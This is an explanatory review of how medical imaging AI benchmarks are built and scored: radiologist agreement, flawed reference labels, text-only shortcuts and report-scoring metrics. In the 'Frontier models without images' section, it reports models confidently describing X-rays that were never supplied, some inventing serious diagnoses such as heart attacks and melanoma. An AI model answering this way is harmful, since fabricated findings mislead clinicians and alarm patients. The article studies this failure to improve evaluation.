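Corbière and colleagues also made MetricEval-BodyCT, a dataset that shows in unusual detail how far radiologists agree about errors in reports. It tests whether scoring methods rank flawed reports roughly as radiologists do. The team took 100 CT reports from several US centres, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each three times, in a single style per patient, and inserted between zero and seven errors. The three versions therefore differed in content but hardly in style or length.

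Two of four board-certified radiologists compared each of the 300 candidate reports with the original, without knowing which errors the model had inserted. For every error they found, they recorded its type, its line and whether it was significant, meaning it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. Their judgements form the reference, and the inserted errors served only to create reports of varying quality.

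In 600 readings, the radiologists logged 1,582 errors. Of these, 57% were findings that the original did not contain, 14% were errors of certainty (such as changing "possible" to "definite") and 9% were omissions. The radiologists seldom raised false alarms, as they logged only three errors, none of them significant, in 32 readings of the 16 candidates with no inserted errors. On the other candidates, they logged fewer errors than the model had inserted, so they probably missed some.

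The radiologists rated only 29% of the logged errors significant, although the team had meant every inserted error to be significant. Many of the invented findings were harmless, and no doctor would act on them. A designer who had relied on the plan instead of asking radiologists would have greatly overestimated how dangerous the reports were.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if both radiologists put every pair of reports in the same order, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if the orders are opposite. They used tau-b, a version that adjusts for ties. Tau was 0.69 for the total number of errors and 0.40 for significant errors. Without ties, these values would mean that the radiologists ordered about 85% and 70% of pairs the same way.

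Agreement also depended on the type of error. It was 0.82 for invented findings and for measurements, which a reader can check against the original, and 0.59 for errors of certainty. Judging whether an error is significant is harder because it means predicting what another doctor would do with the report. A benchmark designer can therefore count all errors and get a fairly reproducible score made up largely of trivial mistakes, or count only significant ones and get a more relevant score that depends heavily on who does the reading.

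### What disagreement does to scores

People often treat agreement between experts as a ceiling, meaning that a benchmark can't show further improvement once a system agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. On MetricEval-BodyCT, RadMatch, the team's scoring method, reached a tau of 0.45 with the radiologists on significant errors, slightly above the radiologists' 0.40 with each other. The 95% intervals (0.40 to 0.50 and 0.31 to 0.49) overlap heavily, so this doesn't show that RadMatch judges significance better than a radiologist.

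A system can also exceed the ceiling set by agreement between two radiologists, because a comparison between two radiologists includes the quirks of both, while a comparison between a system and one radiologist includes only that radiologist's quirks. For ordinary correlations with independent quirks, if two radiologists correlate at 0.40, a perfect measure of what they have in common would correlate with each of them at about 0.63, the square root of 0.40. Tau doesn't follow this rule exactly, but a score of 0.45 probably leaves room for improvement. Averaging more readers would also make the reference more reliable. By the same reasoning, two separate averages of four radiologists each would correlate at about 0.73.

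For simple labels, Elangovan and colleagues model the accuracy ceiling with a biased coin. Suppose the reference is the majority vote, and a share p of experts would vote with the majority on each case. Another expert from the same group then has an expected accuracy of p. If p is 0.6, the chance that this expert matches the reference on at least 80 of 100 cases is about 1 in 60,000. If p is 0.9, the chance is 99%.

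They tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert that five radiologists had labelled, and compared three other radiologists against those labels. The three were right 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% of the time when the vote was 3 to 2, close to the predicted 60%.

Disputed cases also hide differences between systems. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the three radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 on unanimous cases, more than 22 points ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the 3-to-2 cases, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the four models tested scored about 0.76. A benchmark made up mostly of such cases would have suggested that the models were as good as radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement, which requires the designer to keep the individual votes.

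### How a flawed reference can reverse a ranking

Random errors in the reference do relatively little harm to a ranking. If a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a system with true accuracy a will on average score a(1 − 2e) + e. With 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8, but the better system stays ahead. *From Small to Large* (2026), a test of twelve models on medical exam questions, fits this pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 of the answers and rejected 125. Removing the questions with rejected answers raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order almost unchanged.

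Errors that a system shares with the annotators are more serious. Suppose 10 of 100 references are wrong, so a perfect reader matches the other 90. A specialised system trained on the same annotators' labels copies 6 of their 10 errors and makes 3 of its own on the other cases. A frontier model, tested zero-shot, copies none of the annotators' errors but makes 5 of its own.

| | Matches on 90 correct references | Matches on 10 wrong references | Score | Actually right |
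|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 90 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Specialised system | 87 | 6 | 93 | 91 |
| Frontier model | 85 | 0 | 85 | 95 |

The specialised system scores 8 points higher than the frontier model although it is right less often, and it also outscores the perfect reader. A system outscores a perfect reader whenever it copies more of the reference's errors than it makes on cases the reference labels correctly.

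Training on the same annotators' labels makes this more likely because people's errors tend to be consistent. If an annotator always calls a certain shadow pneumonia, a system can learn that habit from a few hundred examples and gain a point each time it recurs in the test. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes the same argument about labels from a single annotator. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) provides direct evidence from ordinary language tasks. It tested models on examples written by people who had not contributed to the training data, and found signs of annotator bias in two of three datasets.

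A model without such training can still share the annotators' errors, because a misleading image may mislead both. Training on a source also doesn't always produce the best score against it. Most of Fytas and colleagues' models had learned from reports, yet for consolidation and lung opacity they scored higher on average against the image labels. The reports drew on patient histories that the models never saw, which limited how well the models could copy the reports.

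Deliberately hard benchmarks are especially likely to include cases that systems fail only because the reference is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that sets of everyday photographs chosen because models failed on them contained more wrong labels than usual. On 94 of the exam questions in *From Small to Large*, no model gave the official answer and at least eight of the twelve chose the same alternative. The audit rejected the official answer to 59 of these questions.

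### Remedies

One remedy is to keep several experts' answers instead of reducing them to one. Lionetti and colleagues point out that a majority vote treats an image with 6 of 10 votes the same as one with 10 of 10. In their method, the image with 6 votes counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. Weighting the votes this way changed which model came first on several chest X-ray and skin tasks, and rankings varied less when the researchers resampled the annotations. The method doesn't help with an error that all the annotators share, because their votes are then unanimous.

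A reference can also admit more than one answer. For *MedReaMM*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) took diagnoses from published case reports and converted them to codes from the World Health Organization's disease classification. They score a system's answers both by code and by similarity of meaning, so a different name for the same disease can count. Zhou and colleagues' criteria are more flexible, since very different replies can satisfy them. The original doctor's reply served only as a starting point for the criteria, and physicians removed those that were too specific to it. Starting from that reply may still have given the original doctors a slight advantage when Zhou and colleagues compared them with the models. For questions with no valid answer, the audit of medical calculations suggests making "N/A" the correct response.

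Re-reading disputed cases is the most direct remedy, but it can make the problem worse if researchers choose the cases using a single system's output. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, the original diagnosis stood wherever it matched the AI's. Pathologists re-read only the cases where the two differed, and they knew the AI's result. An error shared by the AI and the first pathologist would therefore have gone unnoticed.

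For the specialised system in the table, this procedure would send 7 cases for re-reading: the 4 wrong references it had not copied and its own 3 errors. If the experts judged every case correctly, they would correct the 4 references and the system's score would rise from 93 to 97, although it is right on only 91. If they also re-read the 15 cases on which the frontier model differed from the reference, they would find all ten errors in the reference. The specialised system would then score 91 and the frontier model 95, which is the correct ranking. Researchers should therefore re-read the disagreements of every system, hide the source of each answer, and add a random sample of cases on which everyone agreed. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for language models used as judges, describes shared errors as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations.

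It also helps to have different people label the training and test data, as the 2019 language study proposed. A specialised system then gains nothing from learning one group's labelling habits, though it may still gain from conventions the whole profession shares.

### Who counts as an expert

Specialists' time is expensive, so trained lay annotators sometimes make the labels and specialists review them, as with the surgical video in Skobelev and colleagues' comparison. Whether the reviewed labels count as an "expert reference" depends on the task. A lay person can learn to recognise forceps, but not to judge whether a shadow on a scan needs a biopsy.

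Wei and colleagues had three medical students check whether the text or images of a case gave away its diagnosis (average agreement, kappa = 0.68). Two senior physicians then judged whether the diagnosis was faithful to the source and whether the evidence supported it (kappa = 0.79). In *MedGround* (2026), three trained medical annotators reviewed software-generated image descriptions and locations, and accepted 78% by majority vote.

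Specialist review corrects only the errors that the reviewer notices. If lay annotators mislabel 10% of cases and the specialist catches 60% of those errors, 4% of the reference labels are still wrong. The remaining errors are likely to be the plausible ones, which a system trained on the same annotators' labels may well have learned. The number of labels that reviewers changed is worth publishing but hard to interpret, since few changes could mean either good labels or a hasty review. A better check is to have specialists label a random sample without seeing the lay annotators' labels, then compare the two sets.

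## Checking that a score depends on the image

Even with well-chosen cases and a careful reference, a benchmark can fail to measure image reading if a model can work out the answers from the text. For example, if a question about an X-ray describes a heavy smoker who is coughing up blood, "lung cancer" is a good guess even without the image. Checking for this takes little work, since most of the controls only require rerunning the test with altered inputs.

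### The controls

The simplest control is to run the same questions without the images. If the score hardly falls, the benchmark can't separate models that read images from models that guess well. A stricter version removes the question too and leaves only the answer options. A model that still beats chance must be using cues in how the options are written.

A model may refuse to answer when an image is missing, and most scoring rules count a refusal as an error. The tester can avoid this by substituting another patient's image, ideally one for which a different option is correct. A model that uses the image should then change its answer, while one that relies on the text will repeat it.

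Benchmark designers can also balance the answers, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" and the correct options spread evenly across the letters. If they don't, readers need to compare scores with the majority-class baseline, which is the score for always giving the most common answer. Otherwise, a model that gives every surgeon the same skill rating may look competent. For written reports, the equivalent baseline is a template report that describes normal findings.

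### The mirage score

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, use the word "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image that nobody supplied. Their mirage score is the share of a model's accuracy that remains when the images are gone:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

For *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected Japanese licensing exams for eleven health professions. They tested 20 models on 2,579 questions that included images, once with the images and once without. On questions about radiology images, the six proprietary models averaged 77.3% with the images and 68.1% without them, which gives a mirage score of 68.1 / 77.3, or 0.88.

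This ratio doesn't account for guessing. On balanced yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% by reading the images would still have a mirage score of about 0.67, because it would score 50% by guessing without them. Subtracting the chance score from both figures corrects for this. If chance on the radiology questions is 20%, as it is with five options, the corrected score is 48.1 / 57.3, or 0.84, so guessing explains little of the result.

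A small overall difference can also hide many changes in both directions. Xun and colleagues therefore sort each question into one of four groups: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, or wrong both times. Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, gained only 0.3 points from the images, because they corrected 8.3% of its answers but turned 8.0% from right to wrong.

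Images helped much more on some exams than on others. They raised the proprietary models' accuracy by 5.7 points on the physicians' questions and by 39.8 points on the public health nurses' questions, although there were only 36 of the latter. Nearly half of the physicians' questions with images were about scans, and the text usually described the patient. Almost all of the nurses' questions were about charts and tables whose contents the text did not reveal.

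The medical models gained almost nothing from the images, and they scored no better than chance on questions whose answer options were images. However, the exams are in Japanese, and these models also did badly on the questions without images, where MedGemma 27B scored 60.6%, compared with 95.1% for GPT-5. A model that struggles to understand the question may be unable to use the image, so these results are weak evidence that specialised models ignore images or read X-rays poorly.

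### Frontier models without images

By 2025, frontier models such as GPT-5 were achieving top scores on medical benchmarks. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress-tested such models on multimodal medical benchmarks in *The Illusion of Readiness*, whose title reflects their view that the scores made the models look more ready than they were.

Asadi and colleagues ran four frontier models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and more on the medical benchmarks than on the general ones. The prompts still referred to an image without saying it was missing. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suspect that the model picks up on hidden patterns only when it proceeds as if there were an image, but they have not tested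 this explanation. Testers who tell a model that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how much of a benchmark it can solve from text.

The averages hide large differences between models. The paper's counts for the 2,000 public questions in MedXpertQA-MM give these mirage scores:

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 |
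| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with the images and lowest without them, so its lead came from the images. These counts also contradict the paper's statement that every model's accuracy without images exceeded its gain from adding them, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

In a separate test, the researchers asked 200 questions about images that did not exist, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. Every model described the missing images confidently more than 60% of the time on average. The diagnoses Gemini 3 Pro invented tended to be serious, including heart attacks and melanoma. In a clinic, a failed upload could produce an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

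### Three shortcuts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for the sources of these correct answers in 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets. They describe three shortcuts: the wording of the options, the question text combined with the options, and giveaways in the image itself, such as an arrow pointing to the lesion. Averaged over 13 configurations of open models, accuracy depended on the input as follows:

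| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |
| Random guessing | about 22% |

The question text was by far the most useful shortcut. The options helped partly because the correct one tended to be longer than the rest, and was the longest in 35% of the questions.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models use answer length as a cue by having GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two wrong options in 306 questions and leave the rest unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average across 17 configurations, and the models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often. GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 points and MedGemma 27B lost 9.3. Medical training probably doesn't explain that difference, because one small general-purpose model lost 10.7 points. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage on edits it wrote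 itself.

Arrows and similar giveaways in the image mattered less. Erasing them from 200 images barely changed the scores of GPT-5.4 and MedGemma 27B, though a few other models lost more than three points. An arrow spoils a test of whether a model can find a lesion, but not a test of whether it can identify one that someone has already found.

### Filtering and balancing

Asadi and colleagues propose repairing benchmarks with a procedure called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

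GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% is below chance for questions with five options, but the procedure had removed every question it got right from text alone. A model that ignored the images and always repeated its earlier answers would score zero on the remaining questions, so the low score doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 would have done better by guessing. The researchers therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning. They also report that the ranking changed on two of three benchmarks. Both times, the second and third models swapped places and ended up one or two points apart on roughly 400 to 500 questions, a gap that chance could easily produce.

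The 1,000-question set that Wang and colleagues built by filtering and repairing questions has a similar weakness. Models score 5.2% on it without images, which is so far below chance that the selection must have favoured questions that models get wrong. Some of these are probably bad questions. Medical experts classified 70 errors made on the set and attributed 29 mainly to a problem with the question or its data. This fits the tendency of deliberately hard benchmarks to accumulate faulty reference answers.

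For *NeuroQA*, Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) balanced the answers instead. The benchmark has 56,953 questions about three-dimensional brain MRI scans, generated from 203 templates. They deleted templates where one answer was correct more than 95% of the time, and thinned out those where one answer was correct 70% to 95% of the time. They then made "yes" and "no" equally common, spread the correct options evenly over the four letters, and removed the names of the source datasets from the questions, because a study's name can reveal which disease its patients have.

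They measured the effect with a "text-only floor", which is the score from always giving the most common answer to each template. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the filtering lowered this floor from above 80% to 44.6%, only 5.1 points above chance. On the public test set, the floor is 49.4%, and no model reached it:

| | Accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|
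| Text-only floor | 49.4% |
| Two clinicians, average on 90 questions | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% |
| Small network trained on NeuroQA | 43.7% |
| Random guessing | 39.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 39.2% |

These results don't prove that the frontier models failed to use the scans. A zero-shot model can't know the most common answer to each template. If the researchers worked out those answers on the test set itself, chance imbalances would have raised the floor further, which might explain why the floor is almost five points higher on the test set than on the full set. A fairer control for a zero-shot model is its own score without the scan. Abbasi and colleagues include this control in their protocol but leave each model's results to an online leaderboard.

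Even after text shortcuts are removed, the image may not contain enough information to answer the question, as the clinicians' score suggests. Many of the reference answers come from software that measures brain volumes or from clinical rating scales, and a person can't read these off a scan. But even on the questions that the designers considered answerable by eye, the two clinicians, both still in specialist training, averaged only 50.0%.

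### Surgical questions

A question about a surgical image can reveal its answer by naming the instrument. A bipolar forceps seals blood vessels with an electric current, so a model can guess what "the bipolar" is doing without using the image. For *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of such questions for 1,933 frames from gallbladder operations. The original version names the instrument. The other calls it a "tool" and identifies it by a red box, an arrow, its position or the hand that holds it. Both versions have the same image and correct answer.

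Five models fine-tuned on the original questions all did worse on the reworded ones:

| Model | Type | Original | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2 | General | 77.6% | 73.9% | −3.7 |
| PitVQA-Net | Surgical | 74.1% | 66.8% | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | General | 71.4% | 66.7% | −4.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | General | 71.2% | 63.2% | −8.0 |
| EndoChat | Surgical | 62.4% | 55.2% | −7.2 |

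The surgical models depended on the names at least as much as the general ones did. Some of the loss may have come from unfamiliar wording, since the models had trained only on the original version. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When Shin and colleagues removed the images, the fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision's score on questions about actions fell only from 79.4 to 72.6. It scored 29.7 when they restored the images but removed the instrument's name.

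Before fine-tuning, rewording lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score by only 0.4 points, although that score was just 23% and the researchers used a different scoring method. The model seems to have learned from fine-tuning which action usually goes with which instrument in this dataset.

### Is the patient's history a shortcut?

Radiologists also read the patient's history, and inferring a likely diagnosis from it is part of good medicine. A high score without the image may therefore reflect clinical skill rather than a flaw in the benchmark.

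Asadi and colleagues reply that these benchmarks are meant to measure visual understanding, and that a model should ask for a missing image instead of answering. The second point is unfair to the models on multiple-choice benchmarks, because the researchers' own prompts required them to select an answer. It is more persuasive for the 200 questions about nonexistent images, which had no such instruction.

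The options-only control helps separate the two explanations, because answer options contain no patient history. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to answer using only the options, features such as their length, and the name of the dataset. On one of the six datasets, MedThinkVQA, it scored 57.8%, against 20% for random guessing, which clinical inference can hardly explain. But across all six datasets it scored only 38.1%, well below what many models achieve when they can also read the question. Much of the accuracy that remains without images therefore probably comes from reasoning about the patient.

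Whether this matters depends on the claim. If a hospital wants to know how often a system reaches the right diagnosis from everything in the patient's file, the test should include the patient's history. To support a claim that the system reads scans well, a test has to show how much the scan adds. Wang and colleagues would decide question by question, keeping the clinical details a question needs and removing those that only give away the answer.

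### Running the controls on both systems

General-purpose frontier models tend to benefit from the text of a question because they know more medicine than specialised systems and reason better about it. On the six datasets that Wang and colleagues audited, GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% and MedGemma 27B scored 48.0%, a lead of 25 points. Without the images, they scored 61.6% and 43.9%, a lead of 18 points. About 70% of GPT-5.4's lead therefore did not depend on the images. GPT-5.4 did make better use of the images, gaining 11.7 points from them against MedGemma's 4.1, but that difference is much smaller than its 25-point lead.

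Fine-tuned systems benefit from a different shortcut, the regularities of the dataset they trained on. Asadi and colleagues demonstrated this with a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot accept images. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, it outscored every frontier model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, so a high score on this benchmark does not show that a model can read chest X-rays.

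Controlling for shortcuts in only one of the systems can therefore make the comparison more misleading. If researchers delete the questions that the frontier model solves without images but keep those that the fine-tuned model solves from patterns in the dataset, only the fine-tuned model still benefits from shortcuts. B-Clean avoids this by deleting the questions that either system solves without images.

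If the fine-tuned system has always trained with images, it may behave erratically when they are removed, and its score without them would then understate what it has learned from the text. A better control is to fine-tune a second copy on the same questions without images, as with the ReXVQA model, and report how much the version with images improves on it.

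## Scoring free text against the reference

A benchmark with free-text answers needs a rule for deciding whether an output means the same as the expert reference. Physicians can judge this, but a benchmark may contain thousands of reports, so researchers mostly rely on metrics, programs that turn each comparison into a number. The oldest metrics compare words, while the newest use a large language model (LLM) to compare clinical findings. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects many of both kinds in one open-source package.

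### Shared words and similar words

The simplest method counts the words two texts have in common. Precision is the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal". One output wrongly reports fluid around the lung, and the other is correct:

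| Output | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small pleural effusion. Heart size is normal" (false) | 6 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| "The pleural spaces are clear and the cardiac silhouette is not enlarged" (true) | 2 | 2/12 | 2/7 | 0.21 |

The false report scores four times as high because it differs from the reference by a single word, although that word reverses the meaning.

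BLEU and ROUGE, which come from translation and summarisation research, refine this count but don't solve the problem. BLEU compares runs of one to four words and penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference. It gives the false report 0.81 and the true one zero, because the true report shares no two consecutive words with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the same scores as the simple count.

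This happens with realistic reports too. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. Half of the pairs differed by an error that could affect the patient's care, and the other half harmlessly. At the cut-off where its accuracy on the two halves was closest to equal, BLEU classified only 19% of each correctly. Guessing would get about 50%, so BLEU must usually have scored the harmless changes lower than the errors.

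BERTScore allows for synonyms. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word's meaning and context. BERTScore then matches each word to the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. However, a text can score highly and still contradict the reference.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* sets the scores of several metrics beside a clinician's verdict on whether a radiologist would accept the answer. The table also includes CheXbert and RadGraph, two metrics that extract clinical content from the text:

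| Output | Clinician | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | RadGraph | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cervical spondylosis" | Accepted | 0 | 0 | 0.819 | 0 | 0.609 |
| "Cannot be determined from this image" | Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0.819 | 0 | 0.307 |
| "Pelvic asymmetry" | Rejected | 0 | 0.038 | 0.812 | 0 | 0.653 |
| Chest report by Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | Accepted | 0.054 | 0.199 | 0.855 | 0.184 | 0.624 |
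| Chest report by MedGemma 27B | Rejected | 0.048 | 0.187 | 0.843 | 0.017 | 0.461 |

MedGemma 27B answered "cervical spondylosis" (wear in the neck) where the reference described the same condition in several sentences. Four of the five metrics give this answer the same score as a refusal to answer. The answer "pelvic asymmetry" missed a destructive bone lesion, but it scores higher than the accepted answer on ROUGE-L and CheXbert. The two chest reports describe the same X-ray, and the rejected one rules out an effusion that the reference reports. BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore give the two reports nearly the same score.

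Harrison.ai chose these examples, and the accepted chest report comes from its own system, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. The clinician's standard was also fairly lenient, since "cervical spondylosis" leaves out the narrowing that could compress a nerve. A metric could reasonably give it partial credit.

### Labels and entities

CheXbert is a model that classifies chest X-ray reports using a fixed list of fourteen labels. Researchers run it on the generated report and the reference and compare the two sets of labels, so a correct paraphrase can get a full score. However, the labels don't record where a finding is or how severe it is. A generated report that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side can have the same labels as the reference.

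CheXbert also misses any finding outside its list. Zhang and colleagues built Ran Score on 21 labels, adding findings such as cavities and cysts, calcification, and airway abnormalities. They had an LLM extract the labels, using instructions that radiologists helped refine. On the labels both systems cover, it scored 15.7 percentage points higher than CheXbert. Ran Score averages F1 over the labels with equal weight, so rare diseases count as much as common ones.

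RadGraph extracts clinical terms and the relations between them, such as an effusion and its location, and calculates F1 over what the two texts share. This preserves more detail than a list of labels, but it depends on the extraction software and still penalises unfamiliar wording, as the zero for "Cervical spondylosis" shows. RaTEScore compares the extracted terms by meaning, so it handles synonyms better. RadCliQ combines several metrics in a formula fitted to radiologists' error counts, so it has many of the same weaknesses as those metrics.

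Harrison.ai's own score extends RadGraph with a dictionary of synonyms and gives no credit when an output contradicts the reference. A report on a neck X-ray that the clinician had accepted still failed, because some of the changes were listed at different vertebrae in the report and the reference. For long reports, the company therefore adds an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output.

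### Counting errors with a language model

An LLM judge can recognise that "the pleural spaces are clear" and "no pleural effusion" describe the same finding. *GREEN* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare references with altered reports, then trained a smaller model on its analyses. GREEN sorts errors into six types and labels each error as clinically significant or not. *RadReason* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the types as false findings, omissions, wrong location, wrong severity, incorrect comparisons with an earlier scan and missing comparisons. The GREEN score is the number of matching findings divided by the total number of matching findings and clinically significant errors.

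*MAIRA-2* (2024) introduced RadFact, which splits the generated report and the reference report into phrases with one finding each. An LLM checks whether the reference supports each generated phrase, which gives precision, and whether the generated report supports each reference phrase, which gives recall. In one example, the reference supported everything the model had written, so precision was 1.0, but the model had left out part of the reference, so recall was 0.75. Reporting the two scores separately distinguishes invented findings from omissions, but RadFact counts missing an old rib fracture the same as missing a collapsed lung.

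Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, weight abnormal findings by their importance. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, one that needs less urgent action 0.5, and one that needs no action but is worth recording 0.25. Harmless changes expected at the patient's age have a weight of 0. The LLM judge takes the patient's age and the reason for the scan into account, so calcium in the aorta counts for nothing at 75 but may count at 25. When the reference contains weighted findings, the basic score is:

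S = (C − E) / W

The score is (C − E) / W, where W is the total weight of the abnormal findings in the reference, C is the credit for correctly reported findings after deductions for errors such as the wrong side, and E is the weight of false findings. Suppose the reference reports a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung under pressure, weight 1) and a lung nodule (weight 0.5). An output that reports the pneumothorax, misses the nodule and adds a false moderate effusion (weight 0.5) scores (1 − 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.33. A further step keeps negative scores above −1.

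An output that reports no abnormalities for this patient scores 0, the same as a normal template. A negative score therefore suggests that a radiologist would spend more effort correcting the output than editing a template. CRIMSON leaves out normal findings because radiologists vary in how many they mention. As a result, it can't penalise a report for omitting "no pulmonary embolism", even when the doctor ordered the scan to check for one.

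CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30 of the difficult comparisons in RadJudge, which three radiologists reviewed. GREEN came second with 10 correct, and ROUGE-L got 2. But Baharoon and colleagues compiled the set themselves around the principles behind CRIMSON, including sensitivity to the patient's age, so the perfect score is weak evidence that CRIMSON would do as well on ordinary reports.

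### Matching findings one by one

An error count from a single LLM call is hard to check. Finding-level scoring divides the work into smaller decisions and records each one. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 for two narrow tasks and leaves the scoring to fixed code. GPT-5 first rewrites both reports as short sentences, each about one body site and one finding. It then pairs sentences with compatible meanings, but is not allowed to pair two that can't both be true. "Effusion" therefore gets no credit against "no effusion", despite the similar wording.

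A pair of equivalent sentences earns a full point, and a pair earns less if one sentence is broader than the other or lacks detail. The code then calculates F1 separately for abnormal and normal findings as 2M / (2M + U), where M is the total credit from matched pairs and U is the number of unmatched sentences in both reports. The final score is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the F1 for abnormal findings and 10% on the F1 for normal findings.

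In one chest X-ray example, the reference has six abnormal sentences. The output matches four of them but describes a curved spine and a prominent aorta as normal. The abnormal F1 is 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.80. Fifteen normal sentences match and the two false statements of normality do not, so the normal F1 is 30 / (30 + 2), or 0.94. The final score is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.94, or 0.81.

To test RadSEM, Yang and colleagues produced five versions of each of 2,448 reports, ranging from a harmless rewording to a version with every finding reversed. RadSEM ranked all five correctly for 81.9% of the reports, compared with 22.4% for RaTEScore and 5.3% for GREEN. The test suits RadSEM unusually well because the team made the versions by editing the same kind of one-finding sentences that RadSEM compares. The team also set the correct order itself rather than basing it on radiologists' ratings.

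### RadMatch on one pair of reports

RadMatch, by Corbière and colleagues, has more extensive evidence from radiologists. One of its examples is a scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The reference reports no embolism, but it does report fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema), effusions on both sides, a mildly enlarged heart and wear in the spine. The output never mentions embolism, states that there is no oedema and adds pneumonia.

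In the first stage, extraction, an LLM splits each report into single findings. It records whether each finding is normal or abnormal, along with details such as side and measurements, and rates its importance as critical, urgent, notable or routine. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical here because it answers the question behind the scan. A negative statement that answers no clinical question would be routine.

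In the second stage, matching, the LLM groups findings about the same thing, whatever the wording. It matches the reference's "moderate bilateral pleural effusions" to two separate findings in the output, a small effusion on the right and a moderate one on the left. It also matches the reference's oedema to the output's statement that there is none, so the contradiction counts as one error instead of an omission plus a false finding. A program checks that the LLM has accounted for every finding and repeats the call if it hasn't.

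In the third stage, grading, fixed rules compare features such as presence and side, and the LLM grades less structured ones such as severity and diagnosis. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management. The results for this pair are:

| Reference | Output | Verdict | Significant error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Missing | Yes, critical |
| Moderate pulmonary oedema | No pulmonary oedema | Incorrect | Yes, urgent |
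| Not mentioned | Pneumonia in the right lung | Unsupported | Yes, urgent |
| Moderate effusions on both sides | Small right and moderate left effusions | Partly correct | No, minor difference |
| Mildly enlarged heart | Mildly enlarged heart | Correct | No |
| Wear in the spine | Same wear, but a different trend since the last scan | Incorrect | No, routine finding |

RadMatch's main metric is the number of significant errors, sER:

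sER = number of errors that are critical, urgent or notable

An error takes the highest level of any finding involved. Denying oedema is therefore an urgent error, even though a normal statement would usually be routine. For this pair, sER is 3, counting two errors on findings in the reference and one unsupported finding.

These rules remove some of the penalty for differing from the reference's style, since an output loses nothing for leaving out routine normal statements or adding its own. But RadMatch treats any abnormality that the reference doesn't mention as absent, so if the output reports a real abnormality that the original radiologist left out, it counts as an error.

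### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers test metrics by checking whether they rank reports in the same order as radiologists' error counts do. The table below shows this agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, on four datasets. ReXVal has 200 chest X-ray reports, which six radiologists checked against their references. RadEvalExpert has 624 model-written chest X-ray reports, and RadPref has 200. MetricEval-BodyCT has the 300 altered CT reports described earlier. The ReXVal column covers all errors, and the other columns cover only significant ones.

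| | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Single call to the same LLM judge | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
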